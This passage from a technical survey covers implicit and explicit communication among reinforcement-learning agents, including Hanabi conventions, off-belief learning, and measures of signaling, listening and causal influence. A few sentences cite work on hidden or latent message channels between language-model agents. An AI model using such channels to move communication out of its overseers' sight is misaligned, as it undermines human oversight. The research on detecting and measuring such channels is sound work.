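The agents averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi, or 23.92 under the strict rule that a team scores zero if it loses all three lives. One of their conventions closely resembled the example above. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner played its newest card next more than 80 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues also found that estimates of the players' hands were about 40 per cent less uncertain when they used what the actions implied as well as the literal hints and the visible cards.

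Keeping a public estimate of all hidden cards takes a lot of computation and some knowledge of the game's rules. Hu and Foerster look for a simpler way to reduce the noise that exploration causes. A common exploration rule takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. For example, a player might bid high on every strong hand and low on every weak one, except when exploring. If ε is 0.2, a high bid raises the probability of a strong hand from 0.5 to only 0.9. If ε is 1, the probability stays at 0.5.

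In the Simplified Action Decoder, an agent produces two actions per turn during training. The environment carries out the exploratory one, and the partner also sees the one the agent judged best. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and the partner needs to see only the one carried out.

Hu and Foerster first tried this on a small card game. Each of two players holds card 1 or card 2, and the first player's action is the only clue to its card. If both players always choose their second action, they earn 8 points whatever cards they hold, but they can earn 10 if they communicate through the first player's action. Ordinary learners averaged about 9.5 points, and learners with the extra input averaged 9.97. In full Hanabi with five players, the mean score over 13 training runs was 22.06, compared with 21.18 for the stronger baseline, but there was no improvement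 with three players.

The extra input is an explicit message channel that helps the agents learn to communicate implicitly, and they later lose it.

### Conventions that outsiders cannot read

All these agents trained with the partners they later played with. This hides the risk that they would misunderstand a partner trained separately, which the small card game can illustrate. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the game's original payoffs allow only one best code, in which the first player chooses action A with card 2 and action C with card 1. Two agents trained separately could therefore arrive at the same code. If the payoffs are made symmetrical, two codes are equally good, and separately trained agents may well pick different ones.

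*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to stop agents from developing such private conventions. The agents interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had produced them, while expecting future actions to come from the policy they are learning, π₁. If π₀ picks actions at random, π₀(a | x) is the same for every x, so the update leaves B(x) unchanged. Agents then learn nothing from the choice of an action, but they still learn from its visible effects, because a card that a hint identifies as green is green even if a random player gave the hint.

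A toy game shows the consequences. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can use a light bulb to signal to Bob, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or opt out for 0.5. If he interprets the bulb as if Alice had used it at random, he still considers a cat and a dog equally likely, so guessing is worth zero on average and he opts out. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from the bulb, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier.

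Agents trained in the ordinary way used the bulb and earned 10 with their own partners. With partners from other training runs, they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. The off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with everyone. They still communicated, but only through environment information, and Alice gave up a good deal of reward to do so. This strategy depends on applying the random policy only to the past. If Alice also expected Bob to act randomly in future, she would end the game at once, because he would ignore what he saw.

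Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ determines π₁ uniquely if players take turns and choose with a fixed degree of randomness. Separate training runs should therefore agree. The method can also be repeated, with π₁ taking the place of π₀, which lets choice information back in one step at a time. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner hinted as a sensible level-1 player would, and draws conclusions from that. Average scores in two-player Hanabi were as follows:

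| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With an imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row used a different network design, which could explain small differences in score, but the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 is far too large for that. In the second row, agents scored almost 21 points out of 25 with literal information alone.

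*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far players go beyond literal information. For each card played, the researchers calculate the probability of failure from the literal hints and visible cards alone. If a card could be any of eight copies and three of them are playable, this probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of humans and rose from 1.6 to 21.7 over five levels of off-belief agents.

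The human games came from an online community that publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. If the shuffle is fair and players use only what the game shows them, a positive gap proves that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond the hints' literal content. It doesn't prove that the two players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a gap. That preference may explain the small gap at level 1.

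*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. Humans were furthest ahead of the agents when a hint touched one card but pointed to another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for humans and 14 for level-5 agents. Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the agents from playing cards in situations with a large gap, and compared the loss with that from blocking equally frequent plays at random. The loss was small when one situation was blocked, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in others. When several were blocked together, the loss was 1.84 points of score, compared with 0.77 for the sum of the separate losses. Blocking one situation at a time can therefore seriously underestimate how much agents rely on conventions.

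### Actions as a shared alphabet

Inferring hidden facts from a partner's actions takes more computation as games grow. Wang and colleagues avoid this inference by giving all agents, in advance, a shared code for turning messages into actions. Their Implicit Channel Protocol sends messages through scouting actions, which mainly change what agents observe. These actions either leave the state of the game unchanged or all affect it in the same way. At each step, an agent either takes an ordinary action or sends a message. If it sends a message, a network chooses which one, such as number 5, and a fixed map turns it into a scouting action. The other agents see the action and reverse the map to recover the 5. In the simplest version, the map pairs messages with actions at random before training starts.

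In the Guessing Numbers game, each of three agents has a digit that only the others can see. A hint reveals whether one of the seven segments of another agent's digit, as on a calculator display, is lit. Agents that used the protocol needed about 8.6 steps per game, compared with 12.4 for the baselines. Three of these steps are the guesses themselves, so the number of hints fell by about 40 per cent, from 9.4 to 5.6. This reduction is plausible because whether a segment is lit conveys at most one bit, while the choice among 14 possible hints can convey up to log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, more than the 3.3 or so needed to identify a digit.

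In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a grid, and each can see everyone's goal but its own. A scouting action uncovers a neighbouring cell. Agents with the protocol scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines. In four-player Hanabi, where hints serve as the scouting actions, the best version averaged 24.91 points and scored perfectly in 91 per cent of games. The Simplified Action Decoder's best four-player run had averaged 23.81 points and scored perfectly in 41 per cent of games. Both sets of Hanabi results come from the best of several training runs, so they do not show how well a typical run does.

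A code that agents receive in advance is still implicit communication by the channel criterion. But the earlier reservation about Hanabi hints applies to all scouting actions. Their effects on the game hardly depend on which one the agent picks, so they are effectively a message channel. The observer can look up in the code why its partner acted as it did instead of having to work it out.

The protocol is also only partly learned. The designers supply the map, while training determines when agents send message 5 and how they respond to it. Bridge partners similarly agree on what their bids mean before they play. Nobody supplied the meaning of the red and yellow hints that Foerster and colleagues' agents used, so those hints are stronger evidence that agents discovered a way to communicate through their behaviour than the Implicit Channel Protocol's scores are.

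### One hint for three players

The best Hanabi version owes much to another piece of design, a code from puzzles in which people have to guess the colour of their own hats. Suppose that three players have the numbers 3, 6 and 5 on their hats, each between 0 and 7, and can see all the numbers but their own. A fourth player sees all three, adds them up and announces the remainder after division by 8:

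3 + 6 + 5 = 14, and 14 mod 8 = 6.

The player with the 3 sees 6 and 5, which add up to 11 and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. The player subtracts this remainder from the announced 6 to get 3, their own number. The player with the 6 sees 3 and 5, which leave a remainder of 0, and calculates 6 − 0 = 6. The player with the 5 sees 3 and 6, which leave 1, and calculates 6 − 1 = 5. All three players learn their own numbers from a single announcement with eight possible values.

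In Hanabi, the hat numbers stand for messages about each player's cards. All players use the same learned rule to work out which message each of the others should receive. The sender adds up the messages and gives the hint that stands for the remainder. Each receiver sees the other receivers' cards, so it can work out their messages and subtract them to find its own.

If all hat numbers are equally likely and independent, the mutual information between the announced 6 and any one player's number is zero, but it rises to the full three bits given the other two numbers. The code is also fragile. If the player with the 3 mistakes the 6 for a 7, they will calculate their own number as 2.

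Such codes give two players little benefit, since there is only one receiver. For three to five players, Hu and Foerster note that hand-written programs that use these codes come close to perfect scores without any learning. Much of the lead over the Simplified Action Decoder may therefore come from the code. Wang and colleagues' contribution is to show that agents can learn what to say with it.

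### Replacing messages

The agents in the version that scored 24.91 learned their messages on a direct channel rather than through hints. In this form of training, the designers then assign the messages to scouting actions, and the agents adjust to communicating through those actions. The same content thus moves from explicit to implicit communication. This can even help slightly, because a hint also has literal content. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the assignment of messages to hints six times and retrained only the choice of actions, some of the shuffled versions scored higher than before.

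Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, withdraw the messages without assigning them to any actions. At first, each agent receives a summary v of its teammates' internal states, weighted by relevance. At the same time, it learns to produce an estimate v̂ of this summary from its own past observations and actions. Its policy receives the mixture

(1 − α)v̂ + αv,

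where α falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. A second training objective reduces the squared difference between v̂ and v. By the end, the agents act on their own estimates alone. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, they did about as well as agents that kept their messages, and sometimes better. In the hardest battles, standard methods without messages did poorly.

This success does not show that the agents communicate through their actions. An agent's estimate can contain no more information about a teammate than the agent's own history does. In the corridor, let v be 0 when the target is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. A follower that can see the scout step towards the target can estimate v well, and has replaced an explicit message with an implicit one. A follower that cannot see anything relevant does best by estimating 0.5 every time, which does not help it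 find the target. The follower may also see the target's shadow for itself, in which case the messages were redundant from the start. Li and colleagues report win rates, which cannot be used to distinguish an agent that learns from its teammates' movements from one that does not need them. One could test for the difference by comparing the trained agent's estimates when those movements are visible and when they are hidden.

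Agents also request fewer messages when each request takes time. In the maze experiments of Kalinowska and colleagues, listeners that had no memory and had to pause for each message made close to the minimum number of requests. They asked about 2.06 times per episode with a partial view, where the minimum was two, and about 9.76 times with no view, where it was nine. With a partial view, they asked mostly at junctions. Even listeners with memory, which could have asked at any point, tended to wait until they had to turn.

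With a fixed penalty on each of the speaker's messages, few pairs learned to solve the task reliably, because speakers almost stopped sending messages before a code could develop. When the penalty started at zero and grew during training, the pairs learned but kept sending nearly as many messages as before.

Pauses reduce the listener's return much less than message penalties do, which helps explain why they worked better. With a discount factor of 0.99, two pauses on a nine-step route reduce the return from about 0.91 to 0.90, while nine messages at a penalty of 0.05 each reduce it by 0.45. A listener that never finds the target has no reward to delay, so pausing doesn't lower its return while the code is still developing. In some mazes, however, the pauses left listeners with slightly longer routes than agents that received messages without a penalty.

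The speaker in these experiments is outside the maze, so it can't inform anyone by moving. When the listener stops asking, it relies on its own view of the corridor, and no implicit communication replaces the missing messages.

### The cost of doing two jobs at once

Wittner observes that implicit methods often perform worse than explicit ones, because an action that has to serve the task and also inform a partner may not be the best one for either purpose. A simple example is the scout that gives up fruit to show its partner where the target is. As before, the fruit lies on the target's side in seven episodes out of ten, and we now say it is worth f. If the follower copies the scout's direction, a scout that always goes for the fruit earns the team f + 0.7 on average, and one that always goes to the target's side earns 0.7f + 1. Informing the follower is therefore worthwhile only if f is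 less than 1. With a free message channel, the scout could fetch the fruit and tell the follower where the target is, earning the team f + 1. Without the channel, the team earns 0.3f less on average if the scout always goes to the target's side, and 0.3 less if it always goes for the fruit.

Trained agents can also hurt their own results by using actions to inform a partner. Foerster and colleagues found that their Hanabi agents sometimes gave up a life to tell their partner something, by trying to play a card that did not fit. Because bridge bids can only rise, a pair that exchanges too much information may have to promise more tricks than it can win.

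The Implicit Channel Protocol avoids most of this harm to the task by choosing suitable actions to carry messages. Once a Hanabi player has decided to use a token on a hint, it can pick whichever hint carries the right message without further harm. Many environments have no such actions, and Wang and colleagues leave open how agents there could find actions that inform their partners without much harm to the task.

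## Testing whether messages are sent and used

A message channel lets agents inform each other without giving up useful actions, but a trained pair may not use it. The speaker may send noise, or the listener may ignore what it receives. Lowe and colleagues therefore test sending and listening separately. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if it behaves differently because of the messages it receives.

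### Definitions

Let m̄, ō and ā be the sequences of messages, observations and actions of one agent over an episode. The agent shows positive signaling if

I(m̄; ō) > 0 or I(m̄; ā) > 0,

that is, if its messages share any information with its observations or its actions. An agent with policy π shows positive listening if another agent can send it some message m for which

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0,

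where 0 is a string of zeros in place of the message. The bars stand for a distance between the courses of events that the agent's policy would lead to in the two cases.

Either condition can hold without the other. A scout can report the target's position perfectly to a follower that ignores the report, and a follower can react to symbols that the scout picks at random. Both conditions are also very easy to meet. A follower that turns left with probability 0.501 after A and 0.5 after silence technically counts as listening. Lowe and colleagues accept that most agents with a channel will meet the definitions to some degree, so the practical question is how much they signal and listen.

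If a message is compared only with silence, a follower that walks left on receiving any symbol counts as a listener, even though it cannot tell A from B. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) adds a count to the definition. An agent listens with sensitivity s if its response to a received message differs from its response to at least s other messages. With five possible messages, including silence, the follower that always walks left on receiving a symbol has a sensitivity of 1, and a follower that responds differently to all five has a sensitivity of 4. The count doesn't measure how large the differences are or whether they help with the task.

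Cope and Schoots also narrow down what a message is about. Let V be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and W a part of it. The message m signals W if

P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W).

For example, a scout may see both the target and a lamp. Its symbol signals the target if, for someone who already knows where the lamp is, learning the target's position would change the odds that the scout sends A.

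The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a looser definition of listening, which counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. Such listening may not show in the agent's behaviour, so a researcher would have to look for it inside the network.

### Counting messages and actions

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

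SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a and messages m. To estimate it, a researcher runs many episodes and counts how often each message precedes each action. It tests positive signaling, and only one kind of it. A scout that reports the target's position and then always stands still has a speaker consistency of zero, because its own action never varies.

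Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but a is now the *other* agent's next action. Researchers also apply it to movements instead of messages. It is meant to detect positive listening, but Lowe and colleagues describe a case where it fails. Two players each have two actions, and random payoffs change every round. Player 1 always announces truthfully which action it will take. Player 2 knows the payoffs and picks the best response. Depending on the payoffs, the best response to "I will take action 1" is either action 1 or action 2. Over many rounds, each announcement precedes each response equally often, so instantaneous coordination is zero on average. The same thing happened in the corridor when A meant "towards the lamp".

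The measure can also be positive when no agent is listening. In the corridor with the broken channel, for example, the lamp alone produced a value of 0.28 bits. A positive value is therefore not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as such.

Two other measures concern only the speaker. Context independence measures how far each concept has its own symbol. For each concept c, such as "left", the researcher finds the message m_c that indicates it most strongly, then averages p(m_c | c) × p(c | m_c) over all concepts. If A always means left and B always means right, the result is 1. The measure tests positive signaling but penalises synonyms. If the scout uses A and C equally often for left, "left" contributes only ½ and the result falls to 0.75, although a follower could still understand every symbol.

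Message entropy measures how unpredictable the speaker's symbol is in a given situation. Low entropy can mean that the speaker consistently uses the same symbol for each thing it sees. But a speaker that sends A in every situation conveys nothing, and its message entropy is also zero, so entropy alone is not a test of signaling or listening.

### Changing the message

The causal influence of communication (CIC) relies on an intervention. The researcher takes one game, keeps the listener's observation o fixed, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and reads the resulting action probabilities from its policy. For that game,

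CIC(o) = Σ p(m) π(a | o, m) log [ π(a | o, m) / p(a) ],

where p(m) is the weight given to message m, and p(a) is the average of π(a | o, m) over all messages with those weights. The researcher then averages the result over many games. Because the calculation is complete within each game, opposite responses in different games no longer cancel out.

In the example with truthful announcements, player 2 has the same best response to both announcements in half of all rounds. In the other half, its response depends entirely on the announcement. If both announcements have equal weight, each of these rounds contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the average over all rounds is about 0.35 nats. Instantaneous coordination is zero for the same player.

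In Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm, the weight p(m) is the probability that the speaker would send m in that particular game. A scout with a perfect code always sends A when the target is on the left, so A has a weight of 1, no other message is compared with it, and CIC is zero. If A and B have equal weight in every game, CIC for the same pair of agents is one bit. Equal weights are therefore safer for well-trained agents, whose messages hardly vary within a situation.

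One-step CIC also measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action, so it misses the effect if the listener remembers a symbol and acts on it three steps later.

### Signaling without listening

Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and could send one of four, six or ten symbols without penalty. In each round, one agent sent a symbol, the other replied with one, and then both acted at the same time. Both agents could see both payoff tables and all the messages. Each agent had its own randomly drawn payoffs, so their interests partly conflicted.

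When payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on one action or, when one agent's gain was the other's loss, cycled through their actions. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. The agents' messages now predicted their actions, and context independence was higher and entropy lower than for random messages, so all the usual indicators pointed to communication.

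They then repeated the training with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but both agents received random ones instead. The average speaker consistency, in nats, was as follows:

| Training condition | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
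| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling made no difference beyond the variation between training runs. Rewards hardly changed either. In the smallest games, they were 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. Under scrambling, partners could not have responded to the message an agent chose, so the messages were at most cues to the sender's next action.

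The correlation came from the design of the networks. Each agent's network had two shared layers, followed by one output for the action and another for the message. The action output can only separate games with straight boundaries, so training on the payoffs moves games that call for different actions far apart in the last shared layer. The message output takes the same layer as input and also separates games with straight boundaries, so even with random weights it will tend to divide them in a similar way.

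A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the shared layer contains a number h, which is 1 when the agent is about to take its first action and −1 when it is about to take its second. The message output has a random weight of 0.7, which gives symbol A a score of 0.7h and symbol B a score of −0.7h. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives A a probability of

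e^0.7 / (e^0.7 + e^−0.7) ≈ 0.80

before the first action, and 0.20 before the second. If the agent takes both actions equally often, speaker consistency is about 0.20 nats, although nobody trained the weight. A weight of −0.7 gives the same result with the symbols swapped. The shared layer is a common cause of the message and the action, much as the lamp was in the corridor.

The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Speaker consistency remained when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, and it nearly disappeared when messages and actions came from separate networks. They write that it disappeared completely, which slightly overstates the result for the 4 × 4 games, where it was 0.12, compared with 0.008 for random messages. The pattern also held when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and used a different learning algorithm.

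### Did anyone listen?

Even an accidental correlation could have been useful to the other agent, but neither learned to exploit it. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to predict the opponent's action from either the inputs or the last hidden layer of an agent's network. Leaving out the opponent's message did not make the predictions noticeably less accurate. Both agents could see the payoff tables, which already contained what the message could have added.

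The causal figures are harder to read, because they do not start from zero:

| | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CIC | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Minimum, when the message has no effect | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Excess | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Mutual information is zero when the message has no effect, but the minimum here equals the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10). Lowe and colleagues do not explain this. The constant would appear if the denominator inside the logarithm were too small by a factor equal to the number of symbols. Only the excess over this minimum measures listening, so a reader who took 1.408 at face value would wrongly conclude that the messages strongly affected the agents.

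For the smallest games, the excess of 0.022 nats is about 6 per cent of the 0.35 nats that a perfect listener with a truthful partner would reach. This average may hide some listening. CIC was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of these games, and if the whole excess came from the other 11 per cent, it would average about 0.2 nats there, which is considerable influence. In the largest games, there was practically no influence. The choice of weights cannot easily explain such low values, since the agents' symbols still varied a good deal within each game.

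Lowe and colleagues claim only that this failure could occur whenever messages and actions share layers, as they often do, not that it is common. The agents in their games also had little reason to talk, because each could work out much of what the other would do. In the corridor example, by contrast, the scout knows something the follower cannot see. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against speaker consistency as a test of communication, but only weak evidence about whether learning agents generally listen.

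Inspecting the weights helps only if all those connecting incoming messages to the listener's network are zero, in which case the agent cannot be listening. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, although the messages had almost no effect.

### Training agents to signal and listen

The same measures can also serve as training targets. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) used them to get agents out of the babbling equilibrium. In the corridor formula, ½ + 2ed, a bias towards signaling pushes e away from zero before the follower responds, and a bias towards listening does the same for d.

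For signaling, Eccles and colleagues started from the mutual information between the message m and the speaker's history x, which is H(m) − H(m | x), where H is entropy. It is highest when the speaker uses all symbols equally often overall but always knows which one to send. Maximising it directly led to poor solutions, so they gave the speaker a bonus of

λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²,

where λ is a weight and H_target is usually about half the maximum entropy. The speaker thus learns to use its whole vocabulary and to choose fairly consistently, without becoming completely rigid.

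For listening, they gave the listener a bonus of

Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

where x is now the listener's history, x′ is that history without any messages, and π̄ is an estimate of what the listener would do on average if it knew only x′. This extends causal influence beyond a single step, because x includes all earlier messages.

They tested the biases on two tasks. In the first, speaker and listener each see a handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum. Without communication, the best possible success rate is 0.1. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search four tunnels. Each condition had 50 training runs:

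| Training bias | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signaling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

A run counted as successful if its final reward exceeded 0.2 in the digit task or 13 in Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best result of any run without a communication channel. Even successful pairs often learned only a limited code, in which the finder reported on one tunnel and left its partner to search the others.

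In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. The listener's potential gain rose first with the signaling bias, and the speaker's rose first with the listening bias. This fits the idea that each bias helps by giving the other agent something to learn from. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, by contrast, produced no successful runs. Eccles and colleagues think this is because a speaker can influence a listener with symbols unrelated to its own digit.

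Agents can satisfy the two biases without solving the task. A scout could describe the lamp, and a follower could respond to every symbol by walking the wrong way. After training with these biases, high signaling and causal influence are no longer independent evidence of useful communication. Eccles and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on messages in Treasure Hunt. In a typical run, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced all messages with this symbol, the collector reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 otherwise. This shows that the collector went where the speaker's use of the symbol suggested, rather than just reacting to it.

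A later paper, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), also includes the causal influence of messages in its training objective. Without that part, agents needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full method.

The biases themselves did less well when *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) retested them. A drone could see which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. Agents with the biases succeeded 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent for agents with the paper's own channel. But agents learned to communicate under all seven published methods tested, so there was hardly any difficulty in learning to communicate for the biases to overcome.

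In a second task, two robot arms moved a shared object and only one arm's controller knew the target. Agents that had to learn a two-bit code succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, not reliably better than the 49 per cent for agents without messages. With a hand-written two-bit code, success rose to 94 per cent. When the learning pair started with a listener already trained on the hand-written code, it succeeded in 86 per cent of cases. The agents could evidently use a code but struggled to find one. The biases address this difficulty, but Chauhan and Bera carried over two other learning methods to this task instead.

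### Measures in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still refer to signaling and listening, but often measure them differently. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) study predators that search a grid for prey and exchange messages by unreliable radio. They use "speaker consistency" to mean how similar agents' messages are on the same kind of occasion. Messages from agents that had just found the prey resembled each other more than other messages did. This is evidence of signaling about an observation, whereas the original measure of speaker consistency concerns the speaker's next action.

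Their measure of positive listening is the gain in reward from communication, which was 1.44 points in the predator game. Lazaridou and Baroni's objection implies that such a gain shows listening only if the two versions differ only in the messages. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had instead tested how well a classifier predicts an agent's actions from the messages the agent receives. This test measures correlation, so a common cause such as the lamp could produce a high score without any listening.

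Agents that signal well do not always coordinate well. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) had two agents trace a star-shaped curve together by moving a single point. Each agent could see one of the point's coordinates well and the other only roughly or not at all. The researchers measured signaling by comparing the distances between messages with the distances between the point's true positions. Messages matched the positions better when the agents kept their internal states private than when messages drew on both agents' internal states, but the agents coordinated better in the second case. Switching off messages made a consistent difference only when each agent could see just one coordinate.

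Other papers combine a measure of signaling with a test of what happens when messages are missing or wrong. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that messages shared far more information with the sender's own state than with the other agent's, and that performance fell by 0.288 without communication. The paper treats this fall only as a check that the code works, because one part of the task was impossible without messages. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports three figures for each of six training runs in a small game with a private target. The most informative symbol carried between 0.98 and 1 bit, changing the message shifted the receiver's action probability by at least 0.995, and shuffling the messages reduced its accuracy to about one half. Together these figures are convincing for that game because they cover the speaker, the listener and the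 result.

Researchers have also adapted the measures to language models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measure listening by comparing the receiver's predictions with and without a message. To measure causal influence, they replace the message with one the sender produced for a different question. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise changes the message while keeping the receiver's input fixed. The replacement still looks like a normal message, so any change in the receiver's behaviour comes from the message's content rather than its presence.

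Zhang and Emu make the same comparison for accuracy, because a receiver can be sensitive to a message without benefiting from it. When the smaller of their two models solved arithmetic problems, the right message lowered accuracy by only one percentage point compared with no message, while a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points. Accuracy was therefore 5.17 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, but comparing accuracy only with and without the channel would have suggested that the messages hardly mattered.

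## Measuring the influence of movement

A scout that cannot send symbols can still influence a follower through its actions. Researchers measure this influence by replacing the message with an action in the formulas used for messages. Action-based instantaneous coordination is I(aᵢ; aⱼ′), the mutual information between agent i's action at one step and agent j's action at the next. Like the message version, it can be zero even when agent j responds to agent i, if j responds to the same action in opposite ways in different situations.

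A message changes only what the receiver observes, so any response to it is a response to information, but an action also changes the world. If the scout stands in a doorway, the follower has to go elsewhere, whether or not it has learned anything. A high influence score can therefore come from pushing and blocking as well as from informing, so it does not by itself show implicit communication.

### A reward for influence

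*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses influence to train agents as well as to describe them. At each step, each agent receives a reward of αe + βc, where e is its reward from the environment, c is its influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights.

The calculation of c starts from the partner's action probabilities given what k actually did. It then replaces k's action with others that k might have taken, while keeping the partner's view and memory as they were. Averaging the results, with each alternative weighted by how likely k was to choose it, gives

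p(aⱼ | z) = Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, z) p(ãₖ | z),

where ãₖ runs over k's possible actions and z stands for the partner's view and memory. This is how the partner would act if it took no account of k's choice. The influence of the actual action aₖ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities,

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) log [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) / p(aⱼ | z) ],

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. With several partners, their values are added together.

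Suppose the follower copies the scout's step with probability 0.9. The scout's influence, in bits, then depends on its own habits:

| How often the scout steps left | Influence of a left step | Influence of a right step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| Always | 0 | (never happens) | 0 |

The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions given z, so in expectation the reward encourages agents to increase it. Instantaneous coordination is not conditioned on z, so it pools all situations, including those in which both agents react to the same thing.

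The table also shows a drawback. Rare actions earn the most, and a scout that has settled on the best action earns nothing, however closely the follower watches it.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents. Each agent got one point for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Selfish agents do badly in both games, although all would gain from cooperating.

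In the basic version, the influencer chose its action first, and its partners received that action as an input even when the influencer was out of sight. The input was a little like a message channel, except that each symbol was also a move with consequences in the environment. Training also required access to the partners' policies.

A later version removed that need. Each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used these predictions to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. It received the influence reward only for partners it could see, because its predictions about them were more accurate. The predictions can still be wrong about responses to actions the agent never takes. If the scout always steps towards the target, its model has no examples of how the follower reacts when the scout steps away.

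The average total reward at the end of training was as follows:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from the agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three influence versions beat the ordinary learners, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five training runs each. Agents that received their partners' actions as input but no influence reward did better than ordinary learners and worse than agents with the reward, so the reward itself helped.

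### The agent that moved only for apples

To find out how influence helped, Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring teams. In one Cleanup team, a single agent, the influencer, had trained with the influence reward. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple.

This made its movements informative. At one moment of high influence, it moved towards an apple that a second agent could not see, and the second agent's action probabilities changed in response. At another, it turned away from the orchard and stayed still, which indicated to an agent that had been cleaning the river that no apples had appeared yet.

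The partner can learn about apples from the influencer's movement only if the influencer sometimes stands still. Suppose there is an apple out of the partner's view one time in five, and the influencer always moves when there is one. If it also always moves when there is none, seeing it move leaves the probability of an apple at 0.2. If it moves half the time when there is none, the probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. If it never moves without an apple, the probability rises to 1.

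This is implicit communication by the channel criterion, and it is probably also a signal, because training rewarded the agent for changing what its partners did, and the agents without that reward kept wandering. However, this example comes from one team, chosen because it did well. In the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so they may have responded to the influencer partly because doing so earned them reward.

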